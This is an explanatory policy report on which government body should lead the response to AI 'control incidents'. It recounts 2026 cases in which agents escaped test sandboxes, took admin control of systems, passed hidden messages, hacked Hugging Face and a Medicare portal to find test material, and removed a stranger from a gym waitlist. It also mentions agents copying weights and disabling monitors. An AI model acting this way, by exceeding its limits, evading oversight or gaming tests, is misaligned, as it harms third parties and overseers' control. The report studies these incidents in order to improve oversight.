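# Which government body should lead the response when an AI system acts against instructions

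## What is an autonomous AI misbehaviour incident, and what does leading the response involve?

An autonomous AI misbehaviour incident occurs when an AI system does something consequential that nobody told it to do. These systems are agents, which are AI models joined to software that lets them use tools, act on their own and keep working towards a goal, often with little human supervision. When an agent exceeds the limits its operator set, someone in government may have to find out what happened, get the system stopped, and warn the people whose computers, money or machinery it has affected. A run of incidents in 2026 made this a practical problem, and governments have still not settled whose job it is.

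Since autumn 2026, many American official documents on the subject have used "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". President Trump ordered the change on 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that the order covers letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents across the executive branch. The order defines super intelligence as whatever the US Code already calls artificial intelligence, so an "SI agent" in a federal document means an AI agent, which need not be the superhuman mind that researchers usually mean by "superintelligence". This definition may change, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI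 ‘super intelligence’*.

Usage is still mixed. *Super intelligence* (2017), the AI topic page of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a revision date one day after the order. Giella found both terms on State and Energy department pages, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

The wording also changed at NIST's AI testing centre, which is now on its third name. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025, SSTI reported, NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and adjusted its priorities. By October 2026 its web page used the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though a news item there still uses the more familiar CAISI.

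### Control incidents and near-misses

The working definitions come from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026). CAISI wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA), a defence intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The document contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks.

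A control incident, in their definition, is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to define the task or keep humans in charge of it. Those limits can be implicit. An action counts only if nobody asked for it and it broke a limit. It doesn't have to cause harm or have an outside victim, so an agent that switches off its own monitoring during a sealed test has caused a control incident. If a fraudster runs an agent and asks it to write convincing scam emails, its compliance is not a control incident, however much damage the emails do.

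A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. If an agent finds a working password for another company's server but a network filter blocks it from connecting, that is probably a near-miss. Near-misses matter because they expose a weak control before the weakness causes harm.

The key term here is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to act. The agencies give prompt injection as an example of what this excludes. In prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent obeys them. The term also excludes backdoors, which are secret triggers deliberately built into a model. In both cases, the agent is following an adversary's instructions.

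The exclusion makes sense because the two kinds of incident call for different responses. After a prompt injection, responders have to find an attacker and fix a vulnerability, which is familiar work for cybersecurity agencies and the police. After a control incident there may be no culprit, and the fault lies somewhere in the model, its training or the limits around it. The two will not always be easy to tell apart. An agent might start by following an injected command and then go well beyond what the attacker wanted. Or an operator might tell an agent to pass a test by any means available, and the agent might break into the server that holds the answers, which the operator never specifically told it to do. Since the definition includes implicit limits, the break-in probably counts as a control incident, but a company that would prefer not to report it could argue that the agent was following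 instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to give agents clear statements of scope and bounds, which would prevent some of these disputes.

The agencies have not been entirely consistent in how they describe control incidents. In a press release of 20 October, NSA (2026) described them more loosely, as significant actions by agents that have real-world effects the user did not intend. A prompt injection would qualify under that description because the user did not intend the result, but the agent that disabled its monitor in a sealed test would not, because nothing outside the test changed. The joint document's definition is better for deciding who should respond because it separates events with an attacker from events without one.

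### How a control incident differs from a cybersecurity incident

US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of an information system, or that breaks or threatens to break the law, security policies or rules of acceptable use. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, the computer system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source in a control incident.

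An event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, such as when an agent breaks into another company's network unprompted. But a control incident can also happen without an attack on any computer. The agencies mention agents that move physical machinery in unauthorised ways, make payments without permission, or contact outsiders on their own initiative. They also list exploiting a misconfiguration left by a human, which seems out of place because the examples are meant to come from outside computing. A cybersecurity team would have little to offer if an agent with valid credentials used a working payment system to send money to the wrong place.

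However, if the legal definition is read literally, many control incidents are also cybersecurity incidents, even when nobody attacked anything. The second half of the definition covers violations of security policy and acceptable-use rules, and an agent that breaks its operator's controls will often have violated one or the other.

The idea of AI as the source of an incident is also recent. When CISA ran its first exercise on AI incidents in 2024, with more than 50 experts, the events in scope were those that endangered the AI system itself, the systems connected to it or the data they held, SecurityWeek reported. In May 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), by a NIST computer scientist, still took much the same view. It listed several roles that AI can play in an incident and matched the working definition, shared with CISA's playbook, to "victim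 or target". The October document came five months later, and any agency whose plans predate it probably prepared for a different kind of event.

### The five tasks of a response

The ten practices tell companies how to prepare for an incident, detect it, respond, recover and report. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that they emphasise models not yet released and models with reduced safeguards. The ninth practice is to notify government. The government then has five tasks: receiving the report, diagnosing the cause, containing the system, helping those affected, and investigating afterwards.

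People reporting an incident need to know where to send the report. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish incident reporting, which is formal notice to a designated government body, from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. For incident reporting, a government has to choose the body, staff it at all hours, and give it people who can tell an urgent report from a trivial one. It also has to protect the reports, because a good one contains trade secrets and may describe an unfixed security flaw. Some reports will come from victims, who may know only that something strange is happening on their network.

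Diagnosis means working out what the agent did, whether anyone was behind it, and whether it is still going on. The developer holds most of the evidence: the instructions, the logs and the model itself. A government therefore needs access to that evidence and staff who can interpret it without relying on the developer's account. Agents do not behave identically each time, so rerunning the same task may fail to reproduce the fault. The cause can also be invisible from outside, and responders will often be unable to rule anything out in the first hours. On 13 November 2026, a telecommunications failure reportedly stopped all flights in the United States. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that when a reporter asked the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be involved, he said that nothing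 could be ruled out.

Containment is usually the developer's job, and it may take minutes if the agent is on the developer's own machines. NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to build the means to block or terminate an agent quickly. The government is needed when the company cannot or will not do this. It then needs the legal power to order a shutdown, or the cooperation of whoever owns the computers running the agent, which may be in another country. The agencies specifically warn that an agent might copy its model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or run the model where nobody is monitoring it. Switching off the original does not end the incident if a copy is running elsewhere.

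Victims, by contrast, need to learn that the incident happened, find out what the agent took or altered, and recover their systems or money. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argued that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The complaint has some merit. One of the ten practices asks companies to coordinate with affected parties, but the practices are written for organisations that train, test or deploy agents, and a hospital that finds an unknown agent in its records system does none of these. The hospital needs staff who can repair its systems on site and a government body it already knows to call.

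Investigation comes last and can take months. It should establish why the agent acted as it did, whether the developer's precautions were reasonable, and what other developers should change. The investigator needs the power to preserve and demand evidence, and some independence from the parties, including any agency that tested the model beforehand and found nothing wrong. The investigator should also examine near-misses.

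### Leading and supporting

A lead agency directs the response and is accountable for it afterwards. Supporting bodies lend staff, laboratories, contacts or legal powers, but they do not set the priorities. One body has to set them because the tasks conflict. Shutting an agent down at once may be safest for its victims, but letting it run under observation for another hour may reveal where its copies are. A public warning protects other firms but may also draw attention to the vulnerability the agent used. Without a lead, each agency will make these choices from its own point of view.

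The lead agency does not have to do all five tasks itself, or be the best at any of them. If it lacks AI specialists, it can borrow some. Legal powers are harder to borrow because an agency generally cannot hand its statutory authority to another, so the lead has to persuade the agency that holds a power to use it.

In some fields, the cause of an incident determines which agency leads. Control Global's *Government and industry organizations’ gaps in understanding control system cybersecurity* quotes an exchange in which Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, was asked about possible tampering with small embedded computers. She answered that a cybersecurity threat would fall to the Department of Justice. The board must also notify law enforcement if it uncovers a possible crime or cyberattack. This arrangement suits accident investigation,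 where the damage is generally over before investigators arrive, but it suits an AI agent that is still running much less well. Whether an event is a control incident depends on whether an attacker was behind it, and nobody may know that on the first day. A government that chooses the lead by cause therefore risks having no lead during the hours when containment matters most. It could instead choose by what is immediately visible, such as whose computers are affected, or name a provisional lead that hands over once the cause is clear.

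Official planning has not gone far on this question. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, as quoted in Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), called for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 people that May, listed clarifying responsibilities as future work, but it named only those of developers, deployers and users.

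### Four types of incident

The right lead may also depend on where the incident happens. Four types cover most of the possibilities, each shown here with an invented example:

- An incident inside a developer's own systems: an agent under test disables the software that monitors it and gives itself access to files outside its task.
- An incident that reaches a third party's computers: an agent working on a security exercise breaks into an unrelated company's server to look for the answer.
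- An incident that does harm in a regulated sector: an agent that handles orders for a stockbroker places large trades that no client or employee requested.
- An incident in which an AI system runs on computers that no single party controls: an agent copies itself to rented machines in several countries and carries on after its developer has shut down the original.

An incident can change type as it unfolds. An agent that disables its monitor in the morning may be on someone else's server by the afternoon, and a government body well placed to handle the first event may have no authority over the second.

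### The candidates and the tests

Three tests help in judging which body should lead. The first is technical capacity, which means having, or being able to obtain within hours, people who understand how an agent works and can check a developer's explanation of what went wrong. The second is legal authority, which depends on whether the law lets the body demand information and order action, or only ask. The third is fit, or how well the body's mission, contacts and habits suit the incident. For example, a body that AI developers trust may have few contacts in hospitals, and one that works in secret may be slow to warn the public.

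CAISI is the candidate closest to the developers. NIST describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems, which it does largely through voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations. NIST also lists a joint pre-deployment test by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), carried out before both dropped "Safety" from their names.

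CISA protects civilian government networks and helps companies defend theirs. Its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* require federal civilian agencies to notify CISA of security incidents in their systems. CISA also rehearses AI security incidents with industry, as described in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

The NSA gathers foreign signals intelligence and provides cybersecurity services, and its Super Intelligence Security Center works on the security of AI. The Trump administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Task Force (the Super Intelligence Force), which Giella said is led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Law-enforcement agencies, led by the Justice Department, investigate crimes and can seek warrants. Sector regulators each oversee one industry, such as aviation, medicines,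 road vehicles or securities, and already deal with its accidents and failures. The remaining candidate is a new body for AI incidents. A legislature could give it any staff and powers, but the body would have to build its expertise and contacts from nothing.

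## What have real incidents required of governments?

In the two best-documented control incidents of 2026, no government discovered the incident on its own or stopped the agent. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health-care system. The Australian government learned of it twelve weeks later from an email. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the two companies worked out together what had happened. Both incidents reached a third party's computers, and OpenAI cooperated in both once it knew, so they provide little evidence about how a government would fare against a company that refused to help.

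### Hugging Face

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published in late August. It is the company's own account, but it is unflattering enough to be fairly credible.

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, one publicly available and the other a research model it never meant to release. The tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off. In May, well before the break-in, agents in training began leaving one another messages in an internal software store, and by 26 May some of the agents had reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. The store crashed on 4 July. The next day responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and revoked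 the agents' credentials. The leaders of incident response did not recognize how important the message-passing was, and testing resumed on 7 July.

By 8 July agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for material to help them complete their tests, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said it also lost several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

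Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing whose agent it was. It announced this on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had touched its data. On 19 July an alert warned OpenAI that agents were misbehaving inside its own systems. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face said its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. This confirmed that the attack had come from OpenAI's agents, a week after the break-in had ended. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

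OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported that all work on the research model's family was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the model. But on 29 July it found one more version and shut that down too. OpenAI was cooperative and had full control of its own machines, yet it needed nine days to find everything it wanted to switch off. A government order might not have made this faster, because the delay came from OpenAI not knowing what was running.

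Public bodies played a small part, as far as has been disclosed. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who said that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed anything. The FBI's response does not appear to be public. The Record reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, since its chief executive, Clem Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, two research organisations and the affected firms, but no government agency. No US law required OpenAI to report the incident, and Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* found little agreement inside the White House in August about who was responsible for AI oversight. OpenAI itself decided to take the largest precaution Gold described,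 halting its training for several weeks.

Australia took the clearest official action. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, published a notice about the incident for businesses and government bodies. Nobody in the Australian government knew then that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its websites five weeks earlier.

### The Medicare portal

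The most complete timeline comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out almost hour by hour. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which Services Australia runs, and retrieved public and non-public files.

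Apparently nobody stopped the event. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs, and then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It emailed an address the public uses to report security flaws. In the email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", reported no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence.

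The table shows how that email moved through the government. The date of the first call back to OpenAI comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's reporting.

| Date in September | Days since the email | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | OpenAI's email arrives at 2.42 am |
| 11 | 1 | Services Australia's security team finds it in a daily check of the inbox |
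| 14 | 4 | The team starts checking whether the flaw is real |
| 15 | 5 | The team confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 19 | 9 | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 22 | 12 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 | 14 | The prime minister announces the incident |

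OpenAI deserves most of the blame for the delay, since it was silent for 84 days and the government for 14. But the government's two weeks are more useful for deciding who should lead. Services Australia had a security operations centre that worked around the clock, yet it read the inbox once a day. Its staff handled the email as they would any report of a flaw, by confirming the flaw and fixing it. They did this competently, but it dealt with only half the problem. The email made plain that an AI model had found the flaw by using it, which raised the questions of what the agent had been doing, whether it had gone anywhere else and whether it was still running. Only OpenAI could answer those questions, and twelve days passed before anyone asked.

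Australia also had an AI Safety Institute, but its staff heard nothing for nine days. Creating an expert body evidently isn't enough if no rule requires whoever is notified first to contact it.

At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the Signals Directorate was helping with a forensic investigation, which would also establish what other government systems the agent had affected. He announced a taskforce under his own department to judge whether existing processes suited such incidents. Its members were the cyber coordinator, the Office of AI, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. He also referred the matter to a parliamentary committee and sought advice on whether to involve the federal police. His department therefore led the review, but it is hard to say who led the response itself between 15 and 24 September.

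Some security researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code sent visitors to a page that needed no login. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wondered why an agent reading a website was getting so much attention. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because OpenAI said in its email that the model had made the server carry out instructions, had read parts of its internal files and had created a small test file, and Services Australia's testers confirmed a vulnerability. But when Martin wrote, neither side had released the agent's activity logs, and without them outsiders can't tell how far the agent went beyond what the site allowed.

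The dispute affects which body should lead. If the site let the agent in, there may have been no intrusion for a cybersecurity agency to handle and no crime for the police to investigate. There could still have been a control incident if the agent went past a limit that OpenAI had set or implied. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its models had accessed Australian government sites in ways they were not authorised to. It had little reason to concede that if it were untrue.

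The company also promised money for cyber defence and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to the parliamentary committee on 6 October. By then the company had given notice of a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

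On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its taskforce's review. One was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour that involves no cyberattack. The government did not release the findings behind the recommendations, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) noted. It also did not create a reporting duty or set a date for one, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Developers were therefore under no more obligation to report a similar case than OpenAI had been in August.

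### Who carried out the five tasks

| Task | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the report | Law enforcement, from the victim | Services Australia, from the developer, after 84 days |
| Diagnosing the cause | The two companies, by comparing evidence | OpenAI for the agent; Services Australia and the Signals Directorate for the server |
| Containing the system | Hugging Face on its own systems, OpenAI at the source | Apparently nobody for the agent; Services Australia for the portal |
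| Helping those affected | Mostly the companies; the Signals Directorate issued a general notice | The government, which was itself the victim |
| Investigating afterwards | OpenAI and reviewers it worked with; any FBI findings are not public | A government taskforce and a parliamentary committee |

Governments did most where they owned the computers. The Australian government could examine the Medicare server because it owned it, and the taskforce could question Services Australia because both answered to the same prime minister. A government would have neither advantage if the victim were a private company. Hugging Face was a private victim, but as an AI company it had the skill to catch an intruder and clean up after it. Other victims were less prominent. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that OpenAI's models had got into four accounts on four services, and that OpenAI would notify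 the owners directly. This left OpenAI, the party responsible for the incident, to decide whom to warn and how much to tell them.

Diagnosis was slow because each company held half of the evidence. Hugging Face had traces that included the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had the agents. A public body that received reports from both companies, and knew whom to call at each AI developer, might have combined the evidence before 20 July. But it would have needed a report from OpenAI, which did not know until 19 July that its agents were loose.

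OpenAI did not know about that break-in, but it had known since 5 July that someone had taken administrator control of an internal system, and its responders had already tied earlier activity there to a hacking test. That takeover was a control incident, and reporting it on 5 July would have given a government six days to act before the first intrusion at Hugging Face. The government might not have used that time. OpenAI's own specialists looked at much the same evidence, treated it largely as a security fault, and restarted the tests two days later. To do better, an agency would have needed someone who could see that the agents' messages to one another were a worse sign than the outage, and the standing to ask OpenAI to wait. This is probably the best argument the case offers for a body with AI expertise, and for collecting reports of incidents that stay within a developer's own systems.

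Neither investigation was both fully independent and public. OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face incident, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behaviour and prepared a separate report. But OpenAI facilitated that review, CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, and no outside body could compel the company to hand over anything it wanted to withhold. In Australia, an official body investigated with the prime minister's backing but kept its findings from the public, so other developers learned more from OpenAI's report than from the government's.

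### Other incidents

Several further cases came to light only because Hugging Face had gone public. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations. Clearwater Security (2026), a security firm, attributes these incidents to a wrongly configured test environment that had internet access. The models treated real systems as part of a simulated exercise, and in one case published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. Much of the fault lay in the human error in the test setup, which an investigator would need to separate from any fault in the model. The owners of those 15 systems also needed a warning, and may not have known that they were part of an AI incident.

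Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said in a post, which Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September, that OpenAI refused to answer. By that date, the company's security team had had the Medicare case on file for nearly four weeks.

The same Fortune article also covered an incident in which OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki. In that case OpenAI did send an incident report to a government body, the European Commission. EU law sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but the Commission would not say when it received this report, so outsiders couldn't judge whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

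A minor case involved an Australian gym. A man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a class, and the assistant used a flaw in the booking system to remove a stranger from the list, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). He had not asked for that method, so this is a control incident if "don't cancel other people's bookings" counts as an implicit limit, as it surely should. He then had the assistant write to the software provider about the flaw, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. No developer was running a test, and no security team was watching. A national agency is very unlikely to lead the response to a lost place in a fitness class, but the same behaviour in a hospital's appointment system would be serious, and the first report might look just as trivial.

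Sorting such reports could become a large job. OpenAI told Martin in September that its review of past agent activity would take months, starting with the most serious incidents and leaving lesser ones, such as agents spamming websites, until later. A government that required every developer to report would receive many minor cases like the gym's for each serious one like Hugging Face's, and the Medicare email shows how easily a serious report can sit in the wrong queue.

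## Who is in charge in the United States today?

No public federal document appears to name a lead agency for control incidents. The closest is a ten-year-old presidential directive on cyber incidents, which gives three parts of the government one job each. When an AI agent breaks into a system, the directive works fairly well for the victim's side of the incident but poorly for dealing with the agent itself. Since July 2025 the Trump administration has added a plan, an executive order, a task force and a set of voluntary practices, but none of them seems to fill the gap.

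### The 2016 directive

President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) in July 2016. According to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*, Obama's homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said companies and citizens too often asked her whom to call for help after an attack, and that the directive would help answer that question.

The White House directive sets principles for handling any cyber incident, but it appoints lead agencies only for "significant" ones. An incident is significant if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. The table shows the three lead agencies, which Dark Reading's *Obama Issues Federal Government Policy For Cyberattack Response* listed at the time.

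| Line of effort | Lead | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI and a joint investigative task force | Collecting evidence, investigating, finding other victims, pursuing the attacker |
| Asset response | Department of Homeland Security, through a cyber centre that is now part of CISA | Helping victims protect and repair their systems |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, through its cyber threat centre | Working out what the threat is and sharing that with the others |

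The three work at the same time. For a given incident, they join a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary coalition of agencies and private-sector partners, according to the law firm Hunton's *White House Releases New Policy on Federal Cyber Incident Response*. Policy questions go to a Cyber Response Group, which the president's cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor" chairs under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). So even for ordinary hacks, the United States has no single lead agency, but it does have one named body for each job, and a hacked company can find out which one it needs.

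PPD-41 still appears to be in force. A presidential policy directive lasts until a president revokes or replaces it, and there is no public sign that one has. Parts of it are out of date. For example, the first Trump administration abolished the cybersecurity coordinator's post in 2018, though the directive's wording about a successor was presumably meant to cover such changes.

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which turns the directive into procedures, also dates from 2016, but its status is less clear. CISA published a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until 15 January 2025, according to SecurityWeek. A new administration took office five days later. CISA doesn't seem to have issued a final version, so the 2016 plan is probably still current.

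### Where a control incident falls outside it

PPD-41 applies only to cyber incidents, which are roughly events that happen on or through a computer network and endanger computers or the information on them. The definition doesn't require malice, so it covers the break-in at Hugging Face. It probably doesn't cover a control incident in which an agent makes an unauthorised payment through a working system.

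The lead agencies take charge only if the incident is also significant. The thefts from Hugging Face were serious for the company, but it would be hard to call them demonstrable harm to the American economy or to public safety. An incident that stays inside a developer's own systems will almost never qualify as significant. The takeover inside OpenAI that preceded the Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified.

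Officials can count related incidents together. Many researchers at AI companies think that hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments over the summer, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Together, these escapes could well be significant. But someone would have to collect the reports to notice that they were related, and no agency has that job.

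If an incident passes both tests, the FBI leads the threat response. In its draft update of the national plan, CISA (2024) described the law-enforcement and intelligence part of a response as attributing the incident and holding the perpetrators accountable. In the Hugging Face case, investigators would have traced the incident to an OpenAI server, with no perpetrator in the usual sense behind it. The FBI could still have helped by finding other victims, but it has no particular reason to be good at explaining why the agent went looking for test material on another company's network. Explaining this requires people who can read a model's logs and training records.

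No federal body is assigned to diagnose why an AI system misbehaved, so developers choose who investigates. Johnson reported that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and wonder why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. The complaint is only partly fair, since OpenAI's lawyers did bring in CrowdStrike, and a conventional security firm may know little about why models misbehave.

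Asset response works better, because CISA can help a victim clean up its network whether the intruder was a criminal, a spy or a test agent. But CISA's job ends at the victim's network. The agent may still be running on the developer's machines or on rented ones, and PPD-41 puts nobody in charge of shutting it down there. Intelligence support probably helps least. Spy agencies are good at finding out what foreign adversaries are doing, but in a control incident most of the facts are in an American company's files.

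The developer doesn't fit neatly into PPD-41, which has roles for the attacker and the "affected entity". A company that has lost control of its agent is partly both. If officials treat it as an affected entity, they would generally defer to it on whether to notify the public and other affected companies. That is considerate to the victim of a hack, but in a control incident it would let the company responsible decide who hears about it, as OpenAI did in July.

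All this is understandable in a document from 2016. The White House presented the directive as part of its work against "malicious cyber activity", and nobody was then planning for software that breaks into systems on its own initiative. But the same assumption persists in newer tools. In November 2026, CISA expanded its incident reporting form to include MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The catalogue would cover an agent that steals passwords, but it describes how an intruder got in, and the urgent question about an agent is often why it tried.

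Reporting is also still optional for most companies. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) directs companies with an AI cybersecurity incident to a voluntary web form. Mascellino reported that a rule that would require critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents was still awaiting White House review in November 2026.

### What the Trump administration has added

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was the first addition, and a sensible one on this subject. The passage Raunak and Cihon reproduced in their workshop slides is about limiting damage to critical services "if systems fail", which covers failures as well as attacks and so leaves room for control incidents. The plan put NIST, including CAISI, in charge of working with industry to include AI in standards and response frameworks. It also called for changes to CISA's response playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs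 would consult their chief AI officers, and it asked the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to encourage companies to share information about AI vulnerabilities.

Several bodies were assigned work, and NIST was given the lead on standards. That role differs from leading a response, because NIST can describe a good shutdown procedure without having staff on duty at night to request a shutdown.

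The plan called for building AI into "existing incident response doctrine", which is quick but keeps that doctrine's gaps. A week later, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a policy research organisation, treated loss of control as its own class of emergency in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. In such an emergency, human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and the results may be catastrophic. Most of the 2026 incidents were far milder. But planners are more likely to ask who will stop an AI system if they start with one that has escaped its overseers than if they start with a hacked server.

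NIST followed up the Action Plan with its workshop on 14 May 2026. The NIST slides on incident reporting referred to a "designated" government body, but nobody appears to have designated one for control incidents since. NIST published its account of the meeting, Internal Report 8621, on 2 November, after the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents. According to the NIST bulletin announcing it, the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The next steps are mostly technical. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, and to look into new resources to help model developers prepare. It also lists work on monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. All of this would make a response easier for whichever agency led it.

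President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, as Lawfare explained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Early access might let officials learn something about a model before it causes trouble. It would have done little about the research model involved in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

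### The Super Intelligence Force

In September Trump called for an "AI czar" and an "AI Force". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with critical infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). It is supposed to address AI's security risks while keeping the country competitive. CISA, which leads asset response under the 2016 arrangements, has no part in it.

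The remit that Geller quoted does not put the Force in charge of an incident. Coordinating engagement could mean only keeping several agencies from contacting the same company at once. In an emergency the Force would probably have more influence than that, because its head, Clayton, runs the intelligence agencies' central office and has the president's backing, and people tend to call whoever seems close to the president. But that is a guess, and a company whose agent is running uncontrolled on someone else's network can't plan around it. Clayton's office already has a role under PPD-41, but that role is intelligence support, the line of effort with the least to do when there is no attacker.

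### "Notify Government"

CAISI, the NSA and CISA released their joint practices twelve days after Trump announced the Force. The ninth practice, "Notify Government", is part of the reporting stage, after coordinating with affected parties and before sharing information publicly. The agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices, but developers are not legally required to follow this one.

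Developers also have a lot of freedom to decide what is serious enough to report. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scoring for control incidents and near-misses, and they list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, two companies could have the same incident and reach different decisions about whether to report it. A company that judged its own incidents as OpenAI judged its internal takeover in July would not have sent a notice, even if the government had a good system for receiving one.

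The company also makes the decisions about containment. Johnson reported that the practices encourage developers to write policies for when to take a model or test offline, and to involve executives more personally in pausing and restarting projects. This is good advice, and it would probably have helped at OpenAI in July.

Neither the practices nor the NSA's press release names a lead agency. The practices could not have settled who leads, because none of the three agencies that wrote them, each from a different department, can give orders to the FBI or to a sector regulator.

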